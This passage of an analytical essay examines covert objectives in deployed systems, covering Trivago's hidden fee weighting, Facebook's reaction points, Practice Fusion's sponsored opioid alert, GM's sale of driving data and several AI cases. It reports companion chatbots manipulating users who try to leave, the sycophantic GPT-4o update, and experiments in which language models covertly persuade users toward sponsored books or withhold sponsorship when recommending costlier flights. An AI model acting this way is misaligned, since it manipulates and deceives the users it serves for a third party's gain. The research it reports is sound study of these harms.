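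Both calculations were valid answers to different questions. Parkes compared the offers to apartments in his neighbourhood, which all rent for about the same amount because nobody visits an overpriced one. Someone studying which of these apartments people choose might conclude that natural light matters and price doesn't. Likewise, offers A and B in the table are so close in price that the fee determines which ranks higher, even at a low weight. A company can therefore truthfully say that price counts most in its formula, even though payments decide most of the close contests. Moshinsky didn't choose between the methods, since the fee was very significant even by Parkes's figures.

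Trivago also argued that a high fee might be a sign of a good offer, because a booking site will pay more per click if it expects more of those clicks to become bookings. Parkes found that where the green offer and the cheapest one differed in extras such as breakfast or free cancellation, the green one tended to have the better extras. The judge still rejected the argument. Nobody had shown how booking sites set their bids, and Parkes hadn't estimated what the extras were worth.

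#### Whether Trivago lost by it

In 2022 the court ordered Trivago to pay A$44.7 million for its conduct between December 2016 and September 2019. Trivago had proposed at most A$15 million and the ACCC at least A$90 million. The penalty judgment, Moshinsky (2022), in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)*, gives unusually good figures on what Trivago earned from the hidden weight. It collected at least A$53 million more in fees than it would have if the same customers had clicked on the cheapest offers. Trivago replied that its true gain was about A$1.7 million, because its profit margin in Australia was only 3.25%.

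The penalty was 26 times the gain by Trivago's estimate, but only 84% of it by the ACCC's. The ACCC's estimate seems closer to the truth, because a high fee on a click costs no more to earn than a low one. Trivago's margin was thin because it spent about three-quarters of its revenue on advertising, which brought more people to the site. Moshinsky counted at least a large part of the extra revenue as a benefit. Legal costs and any reputational loss would add to the penalty, but the fine itself may not have taken back what Trivago gained, even though the regulator won and the court called the conduct extremely serious. Customers had overpaid by about A$30 million, and there was no evidence that Trivago had compensated any of them.

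The judge found that Trivago had designed the algorithm intentionally, but he could not reach a view on the role of its senior managers, and only the company had to pay. According to the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*, Trivago appealed against the finding that it had misled customers and lost in November 2020.

Trivago advertised that it compared prices from over 200 websites, and the firms behind them were bidding for clicks, so many people in the travel business must have understood that fees affected how prominently offers appeared. A covert objective can evidently last for some time even when many people know about it, if none of them gains much by telling the customers.

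### Facebook's points for reactions

Trivago's customers didn't know what the score rewarded. An organization can also announce roughly what a score rewards but conceal what it has learned about the effects. Facebook's 2018 change to its news feed is mostly an example of this.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result. The company did not publish the formula, but Frances Haugen, a former employee, later disclosed internal documents that described it, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported on them in September 2021. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30. According to the documents, Facebook also had a less public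 motive for the change, to reverse a decline in commenting and sharing.

The *Washington Post* reported in October 2021 that the extra weight for emoji reactions, which included an angry face, began in 2017. Each reaction was worth five points, so a post with 250 angry faces and no likes scored 1,250, more than a post with 1,000 likes.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news. Other employees reported that political parties in Europe had complained about the 2018 change. The parties said they now published more attacks on their opponents because positive posts no longer reached people.

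Facebook cut the weight of a reaction from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020 it set the weight of the angry face to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and were as active as before.

So by 2020, at least, the weight on anger was making the product worse and earning Facebook nothing. This gives some support to the fourth premise, that a hidden aim damages the system while it stays secret. But Facebook took about three years to act on it, and other changes did seem to have drawbacks for the company. For political and health topics, Facebook removed a separate boost for posts that it predicted long chains of people would reshare. According to the *Journal*'s documents, Zuckerberg was unwilling in 2020 to extend this more widely if it would materially reduce interactions. Lars Backstrom,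 a Facebook vice-president, told the newspaper that people will find ways to exploit any ranking of this kind, and that the company had a team working on the problem.

It's hard to say how much of this was a covert objective. The general aim was public, but the point values were secret. Few users would have closed their accounts on learning that a reaction counted as five likes, though more might have cared about the 2019 findings, which Facebook did not publish. The closest comparison is a bug that a firm quietly keeps because it is profitable. The boost for reshares fits that comparison better than the weight on the angry face does, because employees argued about the angry face for years and eventually won.

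### Engagement as a proxy measure

Facebook's points counted *engagement*, meaning user activity such as clicks, comments, replies and time spent. A furious comment counts as much as a grateful one under this measure. The owner of a feed presumably wants users to be satisfied enough to keep coming back for years, but satisfaction is hard to measure, while engagement can be counted second by second. Engagement is therefore a *proxy measure*, a quantity that a system maximizes in place of what the deployer wants because it is easy to count.

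In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked for about 800 users in February 2023 with the tweets each user would have seen in chronological order. They asked the users about both sets. Of the political tweets the ranking picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological set, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the ranking's tweets overall, but not its political tweets.

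The researchers also re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it also tended to remove tweets from the other political side.

Twitter published much of its ranking code a few weeks after the experiment, and the weights soon afterwards. A predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Publishing the weights did not change the order of the tweets. Much of the harm that people attribute to secret algorithms comes from ranking by predicted engagement, and would continue under full disclosure. That harm is evidence against maximizing engagement, but only sometimes evidence about concealment.

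### Companion chatbots that resist a goodbye

Some chatbots promote a sponsor's products, but companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, have more reason to promote themselves. Many make more money from subscriptions, advertisements or extras when users stay longer. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

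The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11% to 23% contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations more than half did. An app can therefore often detect when a user is about to leave.

The researchers then sent 1,200 farewells to six popular apps, 200 to each. Each simulated user sent four friendly messages written by the language model GPT-4o, then a stock goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers sorted the replies and identified six tactics. The chatbot might complain that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something the user would miss, act hurt, demand an answer, ignore the goodbye, or speak as if it could physically stop the user from leaving.

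PolyBuzz used one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, was the sixth app and never used any. The paper's overall figure of 37% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the figure to 31%. An earlier version of the paper gave an overall figure of 43%.

#### What the tactics gained

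Experiments with more than 3,300 American adults tested whether the tactics work. In the first, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

All five messages kept people longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent 3.6 further messages on average, compared with 0.23 after the friendly goodbye. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more activity comes from this tactic, though the absolute gain was about three messages and 82 seconds. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, the tactic worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

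Statistical tests suggested that people kept talking out of curiosity after the hint of something more to say, and out of anger after the other messages, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. Anger led them to write more but not to stay longer. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, users repeated that they wanted to leave, many of them politely. One person offered to come back after 8 p.m. A company that tracks only message counts would record all of this as success.

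#### What the tactics might cost

In the last experiment, 1,137 people imagined using an app from a fictional company, Companiona. They read a single farewell and the chatbot's reply, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to quit the app and to criticise it to others, and whether the company should be liable. The table shows these ratings beside the messages people sent in the first experiment.

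| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit | Bad word of mouth | Perceived liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 | 35 | 58 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 | 36 | 64 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 74 | 67 | 76 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 | 52 | 61 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 | 39 | 66 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 70 | 62 | 76 |

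The chatbot that grabbed the user's arm and the one that claimed to exist only for the user did the company the most harm. They also made people more likely to say that the company deserved a lawsuit. Demanding an answer raised people's intention to quit and to complain, but not perceived liability. Asking "You're leaving already?" raised only perceived liability. Hinting that it had one more thing to say, which had kept people longest, did the company no statistically significant harm on any measure.

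People rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, so they partly recognized the manipulation, but they didn't seem to mind enough to leave. This counts against the argument that manipulation defeats itself. A company that tested all five messages could drop the two that annoy people most and keep the one that works best.

These ratings only measure what participants said they would do, though. The participants had no history with the app and judged it on one reply. A real user who hears "one more thing" every night for a month might get tired of it, or might come to depend on the chatbot and never leave. The neutral reply was also rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the alternatives look better than they would have beside a warm goodbye.

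De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the tactics got into the apps. A developer might have written them into a system prompt, or training might have produced them without anyone asking for them. On several of the apps, users create the characters, and a possessive character may be what its creator wanted. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), by Irvine and colleagues at Chai, describes how they trained the company's chatbots to produce longer conversations and reports that more users came back. Yet Chai used manipulative farewells least often of the five commercial apps, so training for engagement doesn't necessarily make chatbots clingy. Without evidence of what the companies knew, the audit can't establish that any of them had a covert objective.

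### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The case of OpenAI's flattering chatbot provides better evidence of what a developer knew. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of its flattery, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In an explanation published that week, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. It thought this had weakened the main reward signal, the score used in training to mark which answers are better, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. The *New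 York Times* later reported that the version OpenAI chose had done well in the trial partly because users were more likely to return the next day.

This is a clear example of a proxy measure going wrong, but it doesn't seem to be a covert objective. There's no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted a sycophantic model, and the company explained the mistake publicly within days. The flattery would also have been hard to keep secret, because it was so exaggerated that ordinary users noticed it and could share screenshots of it. If the same reward had made the model only slightly more agreeable, users might have liked it and OpenAI's measurements would have looked good.

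Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The allegations are still unproven. Consumer law often lets a state win by showing that a company's assurances were misleading, even if the company believed them, so a victory for the states would not by itself prove a covert objective.

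### The trials of Meta

The states' cases against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, have gone much further. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenagers, especially girls. An investigation followed and led to the cases. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and of hiding this from the public.

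Juries began deciding related cases in 2026. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported on 25 March that a Los Angeles jury had found that Meta and YouTube harmed a child, one day after a verdict in New Mexico that campaigners also celebrated. The states' federal trial opened in Oakland, California, in August and ended in its second week, when Meta agreed to settle with 47 states.

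*Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta will set a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop sending them notifications during school hours on weekdays, check ages more strictly, and limit features such as "like" counts. *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (Jones, 2026) gives the more exact sum, which is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The settlement is one of the largest American states have reached in a consumer-protection case. Meta had told the court that the penalties could in theory reach $1.4 trillion.

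Nobody has published an estimate of what Meta earned from the features in question, so it's impossible to say whether $17 billion exceeds the gain. Besides requiring disclosure, the terms restrict how much engagement Meta may seek from children, which suggests that the states saw both the objective and Meta's silence about it as problems.

In September, a second New Mexico jury found that Facebook had deceived users about privacy. That case was about personal data obtained by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, not about young users. *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections* (Schuettler, 2026) reports more than 43 million violations. The state wants the maximum of $5,000 for each, or about $215 billion in total, and the judge has yet to set the amount. But the jurors also decided that the state had not proved that Facebook lied about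 removing harmful content. It may be easier to persuade a jury that a company broke a promise about data than that it misdescribed how it handles billions of posts.

Tennessee took Meta to a jury trial over claims that the company concealed harm to young people's mental health. Meta opened its defence with the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm, who testified that protecting children also protects the company's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. If that is right, Meta had no financial reason to pursue engagement at children's expense, and doing so would have hurt the company even if the objective had stayed hidden.

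Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, had told the Oakland court nearly the opposite, that Meta consistently put profit before safety and focused on how often and how long people used its products. He pointed out that Meta earns nothing from people who stop using its apps, according to Ortutay.

Both men could be right about different periods. A teenager who scrolls until two in the morning adds to this quarter's advertising revenue but may delete the app in two years. Managers who have to show results every few months will mostly notice the revenue.

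## Advice that secretly serves a sponsor

Trivago's customers could at least compare the green offer with the others beside it. People who ask for advice usually want someone else to compare the options, and they often can't judge the recommendation afterwards. For example, a patient whose pain goes away on a strong drug doesn't find out whether a milder one would have worked.

Some deployers run a system that people trust for advice and secretly take money from a sponsor to steer that advice toward the sponsor's interests. The sponsor pays because users trust the system.

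A deployer that sells its assistant's recommendations can use up its users' trust. Suppose shoppers follow the recommendations 60% of the time because the assistant has served them well. Sponsors will pay for a recommendation because shoppers are that likely to follow it. Each time shoppers notice a poor one, they become a little less likely to follow the next, whether it's honest or sponsored, so the deployer has less to sell. But if users can't tell good advice from bad, the deployer might sell recommendations for years without losing their trust.

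### The pain alert in doctors' software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, made software for doctors to keep patients' medical records. According to the law firm Dorsey (2020), the company relied on drug advertising for revenue instead of charging for the software and its support. Such software has to include "clinical decision support", which compares a patient's record with a set of criteria and shows the doctor relevant information during the appointment.

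Practice Fusion let drug companies pay to shape these alerts. The US Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* (2020) alleges that sponsors helped choose the medical guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared, and sometimes drafted its wording. Practice Fusion asked a large opioid maker for nearly $1 million for an alert about pain. The company's marketing department paid for the alert and had input on its design. In its sales pitch, Practice Fusion said the alert would earn back the sponsor's money by leading doctors to prescribe more opioids.

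The alert led to a drop-down menu of treatments that included an opioid painkiller. Opioids are a legitimate treatment for some patients, so a doctor had no particular reason to be suspicious of the menu. But according to Dorsey, the pain alerts departed from the guidelines of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

Clinical alerts appeared about 230 million times between 2016 and 2019, according to a Bloomberg count repeated in an online copy of a Verge story. If all of them were the pain alert, the sponsor paid less than half a cent for each. The Justice Department says doctors wrote "numerous" prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts but gives no number, so it is unknown how many patients received an opioid because of the payment.

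#### The settlement

In January 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million and admitted taking kickbacks from the opioid maker, which the charges call "Pharma Co. X", according to the law firm Covington (2020). It was the first criminal case against a maker of health-records software. Prosecutors agreed to suspend the charges on several conditions, including that an independent body approve any sponsored alert before doctors see it. The company could therefore still take sponsors' money.

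The criminal penalty alone made the opioid deal a very bad one for Practice Fusion. It concerned only that deal and came to just over $26 million, about 26 times what the sponsor had paid. The other $118.6 million of the settlement also covered thirteen more sponsored alerts and an allegation that Practice Fusion had lied to get its software certified, so the full $145 million is not a fair comparison with the sponsors' payments.

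Secrecy did not cause all of this. The criminal charges were for taking kickbacks, which American law forbids in federal health programmes, so telling doctors about the sponsor probably wouldn't have made the deal legal. Disclosure would probably have made the alert less persuasive, though.

The people who agreed to the deal may have lost very little. Another health-software company, Allscripts, bought Practice Fusion in February 2018 and recorded a $145 million charge for the investigations in August 2019, according to ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*. Allscripts' shareholders therefore paid for a deal that others had made, unless the earlier owners had accepted a lower price because of the investigations or had promised to cover the cost. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't name any individual defendants.

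KFF Health News' *Health Tech Company Resolves Allegations It Helped Set Up System* reports that Allscripts said the conduct predated its purchase of the company. The opioid deal did begin before the purchase, but according to the Justice Department's dates, doctors were still prescribing after sponsored alerts in 2019, when Allscripts had owned the company for about a year.

### The sponsored books

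The pain alert showed every doctor the same menu. A language model can do more for a sponsor because it can argue for the product and tailor the argument to each customer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much difference this makes.

Researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. Their program secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

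One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. For one of these groups, the chatbot put sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. For another, the researchers told the model to persuade people to choose sponsored books. A third group got the same persuasion, but with a warning beforehand and "Sponsored" labels. For the last group, the researchers told the model to persuade people without letting them notice.

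Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and which books the system had favoured. The table gives the average share of their answers that were right, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Participants also chose twice whether to give up their book for $1, once before and once after the researchers told them about the sponsorship.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Correct detection | Change in share keeping the book, after learning the truth |
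|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot that persuades | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chatbot that persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot that persuades and hides it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

When researchers told a chatbot to persuade people, the share choosing a sponsored book more than doubled. Talking to a chatbot without that instruction made little difference. The five models tested didn't differ significantly, so a deployer wouldn't need a particular company's model to get this effect.

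#### What the label and the disguise cost

The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, a drop small enough to be chance. Telling the model to hide its intent reduced them by 20.5 points, or a third. Since about 20% of people would have picked a sponsored book anyway, hiding the intent removed roughly half of the increase from persuasion. A shop that openly labelled its sponsored books would have sold more of them than one that tried to hide the persuasion.

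However, the most effective chatbot promoted the books heavily, with no attempt at subtlety, and nobody told its users, the 61.2% group, about sponsors. On these figures, a deployer does best by taking this approach, though its advantage over labelling the books is small and uncertain. The comparison is less certain still because the researchers ran the labelled and disguised versions about two weeks after the others, with new participants.

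The study's analysis of the conversations suggests why the chatbot was less persuasive when it had to hide its intent. The openly persuasive chatbot rarely invented facts. It praised nearly every sponsored book, but the conversations that ended in a sponsored choice differed more in how it treated the alternatives, which it described flatly or with warnings. Its descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average than those of other books. When the model had to hide its intent, that difference fell to 29 words, and it mostly stopped describing the other books flatly. Differences in tactics and wording statistically accounted for over 90% of the gap between the two chatbots. This doesn't prove that those differences caused the gap, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

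A heavy-handed chatbot's bias might not stay hidden for long. When asked directly, 22.3% of the people who used it said they had noticed bias, compared with 14.6% for the disguised version. If every purchase carried a separate chance of noticing at those rates, 92% of customers would have noticed by their tenth purchase, or 79% with the disguise. Both of these projections are probably too high for a real shop, since no survey prompts its customers to think about bias and some people would never notice. Judging by the published figures, about 12% of the search group also suspected bias. They were hardly better than chance at identifying the books, and such vague suspicion wouldn't do a shop much harm.

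#### What happened when people learned the truth

Between 30% and 39% of each group initially kept their book instead of taking the dollar, with no significant differences between groups. People who heard a sponsor's arguments valued their choice about as much as everyone else did, and they rated the experience more highly than the search group did. By contrast, some companion chatbots' clingy goodbyes annoyed users immediately.

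After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share of people who kept their book fell by about five points. Only about a third had kept it in the first place, so roughly one in seven of them changed their minds. For a shop, that would mean a noticeable number of returns, though most buyers would still keep their purchase.

It's hard to say how much of this was a reaction to the secrecy. People who had seen a warning and labels changed their minds just as often as people who had seen neither. Perhaps the first group ignored the labels, or perhaps everyone reacted to the explanation itself, which presented the experiment as a study of manipulation.

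The experiment also leaves out most of the penalties a real deployer might face. Each person chose one inexpensive book, once, from a shop they would never visit again. They couldn't switch to another shop, and no newspaper reported what this one had done. The results are therefore much better evidence of what hidden persuasion can earn in a single sale than of how much exposure would hurt the deployer. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated use could make people trust the chatbot more or make them more sceptical, and that real sponsors could match products to customers, which might make the persuasion stronger than it was with randomly chosen books.

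### The sponsored flights

A deployer that wants a model to favour a sponsor can ask it to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond when such a request conflicts with the customer's interest. Each model played a booking assistant for a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines. Its system prompt suggested, but did not require, giving those airlines priority. A simulated customer then asked for a recommendation, and the model had to choose between a sponsored flight and an unsponsored one that cost about half as much.

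Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it 64% of the time to customers who seemed well off and 49% of the time to those who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer asked to book with a specific airline that wasn't a sponsor. The models often mentioned a sponsored flight anyway. They didn't misstate facts about either flight, but in 65% of these cases, on average, they didn't say that the alternative was sponsored. Claude 4.5 Opus, which had been among the least willing to recommend the expensive flight, left out the sponsorship 98% of the time.

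This makes it easy for a deployer to end up with a covert objective. The travel site asks the model to prioritize sponsors, and the model hides this from users without being asked to. The site becomes responsible for the concealment once it notices and leaves it in, as it would with a profitable bug.

#### How well the deployer controls the model

A prompt gives much less precise control than a weight in a ranking formula. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, many recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases over 90% of the time.

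The size of the deployer's commission also has little effect on what the models recommend, which is a problem for a site that wants to maximize commission. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated parts of the study with ten newer open models and two of the original 23, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the share of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased it by about 80 percentage points.

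Both findings give a little support to the fourth premise, about damage done while the objective stays secret. But the damage looks easy to avoid, because a travel site can choose the flights with an ordinary ranking formula and use the language model only for the wording.

#### A request that removed most of the effect

Maier and colleagues also tested whether customers could counter this by adding a short request to their message, asking the assistant to list all the flights in a neutral comparison table first and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. With the request, sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% across the ten open models, and from 53% to zero across the two OpenAI models.

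The starting figures are uncertain because another language model had to classify the replies. On the same replies from the open models, one classifier labeled 47% as recommending the sponsored flight and another labeled 71%. With the customer's request in place, however, the rate was below 2% under every classifier.

It isn't very surprising that a model picks the cheapest flight when a customer asks for it. When a request didn't mention price and told the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser, the rate stayed at about 20% in the open models. The table also works best when the options differ mainly in price. It would help less with novels, where a flat description can put someone off a book they would have loved. A deployer that saw many customers asking for tables could also leave the cheapest flights out of the list it gives the model.

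Still, the experiment shows that a hidden preference in a prompt can have very little effect on a customer who asks the right question. Most people won't ask, so a travel site could lose the sponsor's commission on careful customers and keep earning it on everyone else. This is similar to economists' models of hidden fees, where informed customers avoid the fee and the rest pay it.

Some customers are also unable to compare options. In another test, the user described financial distress, and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which make small, expensive short-term loans. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted one in all 200 trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues did not try their requests in this test, and they think safety training is the only real protection in such cases.

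### What OpenAI says about advertisements in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free and low-cost plans. By 21 October it offered them in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (2026).

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you", that ChatGPT optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, and that every ad is labeled and separate from the answer. OpenAI repeated this on 5 October when it announced a new ad format with pictures, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

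EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ChatGPT places advertisements. One system writes the reply, while a separate one, with its own models and code, turns the conversation into search queries and looks for matching advertisements. A language model selects candidates, an auction determines the placement and price, and the winning advertisement appears below the reply.

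If OpenAI keeps to this, ChatGPT's advertising is not a covert objective. It would most resemble the chatbot in the book experiment that listed sponsored titles first but described every book neutrally, which hardly changed what people chose. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August, less than 200 days after the launch. OpenAI evidently didn't need to hide its sponsors to sell advertising, though nobody knows how much more it could earn by letting sponsors influence the answers.

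Users have to take the separation largely on trust, since they can't inspect the code. Even with the separation, OpenAI has an incentive to steer conversations toward shopping. Advertisers in most campaigns now pay by the click or aim for a particular result, such as a sale, so OpenAI earns more from a conversation about what to buy than from one about the French Revolution. It could train ChatGPT to bring up shopping more often without any sponsor influencing an answer. There's no sign that it has done this, but it's not clear that doing so would break the promise, which is worded to cover the influence of advertisements on answers.

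The writer John Battelle had a different worry when the test began. OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and new ways for businesses to deal with users, which Battelle called a "wide open hole" in its pledges (*First Look at OpenAI Ads*, 2026). In September OpenAI started testing one such format, Sponsored Agents, which lets a user who clicks on an advertisement start a conversation with a chatbot that the advertiser sponsors (OpenAI, *Reimagining advertising with AI*, 2026).

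The sponsor of a Sponsored Agent influences its answers, but users reach it by clicking on an advertisement and should know whose chatbot it is. In the book experiment, knowing about the sponsorship protected people very little, since more than half of those who saw the warning and labels still chose a sponsored book. If Sponsored Agents are anywhere near as persuasive, OpenAI will have little reason to risk its users' trust by hiding a sponsor in ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

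## Covert data collection

Some deployers have secretly sold information that their systems collected about users. The product still does the job the customer bought it for, but it also collects data about the customer. The deployer hides this because some customers would turn the collection off or buy something else.

Customers may not know that a product collects anything, as when a television secretly records what is on its screen. They may have agreed to the collection in terms that almost nobody reads, as people did with the Sears program that copied their bank statements. Or they may know about the collection but not what the data is for. A driver may know that her car reports its position so that an ambulance can find her after a crash, without knowing that the same data could raise her insurance premium.

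A customer will probably find it hardest to discover an unknown use of data she knows is being collected. For example, an expert who took her car apart would only confirm that it sends its location, which she already knew. The unknown use is in a contract between the manufacturer and a third party.

### General Motors and the insurers

General Motors (GM) sells a service called OnStar, which gives directions and can call an ambulance after a crash. From 2016 to 2024, GM also ran Smart Driver, which it promoted as a way to become a safer driver. According to *GM Agrees to $232.75 Million in Settlements Over Selling Connected Car Data* (Walford, 2026), Smart Driver recorded location, speed, trip length, harsh braking and rapid acceleration.

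According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM sold the data from 2020 to 2024 to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which wanted to build a driver rating to market to insurers. GM's privacy policy stated at the time that it did not sell driving or location data. The FTC separately alleged that insurers used the brokers' reports to set rates and deny people insurance, according to Hunton's *FTC Issues Proposed Order Against GM and OnStar*. These are the regulators' allegations, and GM has settled most of the cases without a court ruling on them.

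Many drivers didn't know that they were in the programme. *GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports the states' allegation that GM paid dealership employees bonuses for enrolling customers and ranked dealerships by their enrolment numbers. Michigan's attorney general said that employees often accepted the terms for customers without telling them. The OnStar app also wrongly told more than 370,000 drivers that they were not enrolled. GM later removed these drivers from the programme without mentioning the mistake, and allegedly let the brokers and insurers keep the data it had already sold them.

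GM almost certainly understood what it was selling. Smalley reports that its contracts indicated that the brokers planned to supply insurers. GM's own privacy rules also required it to tell customers who might receive their data.

#### How drivers found out

A request for personal data was enough to expose GM, without anyone having to examine a car. Kiowa County Press' *GM just paid a record penalty for breaking California privacy law* reports that Los Angeles District Attorney Nathan Hochman traced the case to one person who requested a report on the data held about them and found location data in it. In March 2024 the *New York Times* described a driver of a Chevrolet, a GM brand, whose insurance premium had risen by 21%. An agent told him that his LexisNexis file was a factor. He requested the file, as American law allows, and received 258 pages, which listed 640 trips that he and his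 wife had taken in about six months.

GM could keep its own records secret, but it couldn't stop the brokers from answering such requests. The data was also worth money only if insurers used it, and a higher premium gives a driver a reason to ask questions. Californians had no such clue, because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates, and the state's investigators found that the sales had not raised premiums there. If every state had the same law, GM might have kept the secret for longer, although insurers would have had less use for the data. California's privacy agency began looking into connected cars in 2023, so it might have exposed the sales even without the newspaper.

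GM ended Smart Driver less than two months after the *Times* article, according to Michigan Public's *General Motors agrees to not sell driver behavior data for five years* (2026).

#### The federal order and the state cases

The FTC announced its complaint in January 2025. It gave the order final approval on 14 January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). The order includes no fine, but it bars GM for five years from giving drivers' location or behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, the legal category that includes the two brokers. The rest of the order lasts 20 years. As the FTC describes it, GM must get express consent before it collects, uses or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services. GM must also let customers obtain their data, ask for its deletion,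 opt out of most collection, and turn off precise location tracking if the car's technology allows it.

GM settled with California for $12.75 million in May 2026, subject to court approval and without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles County District Attorney's *General Motors to Pay $12.75M to Settle California Consumer Protection Lawsuit* (2026). On 29 October 2026, GM agreed to pay another $220 million to a coalition of 36 attorneys general. That settlement also requires regular privacy assessments and closer supervision of dealerships, according to the Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces $220M Multistate Settlement with General Motors*. In a 2024 lawsuit that is still open, Texas is seeking a jury trial and up to $10,000 per violation.

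By comparison, GM made only about $20 million nationwide from its sales to the two brokers. Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* reports that nearly 10.3 million drivers were affected, so GM earned about $2 from each. The settlements are almost 12 times the revenue, not counting any payment to Texas. GM would have broken even on the scheme only if its chance of having to pay these settlements had been about one in twelve.

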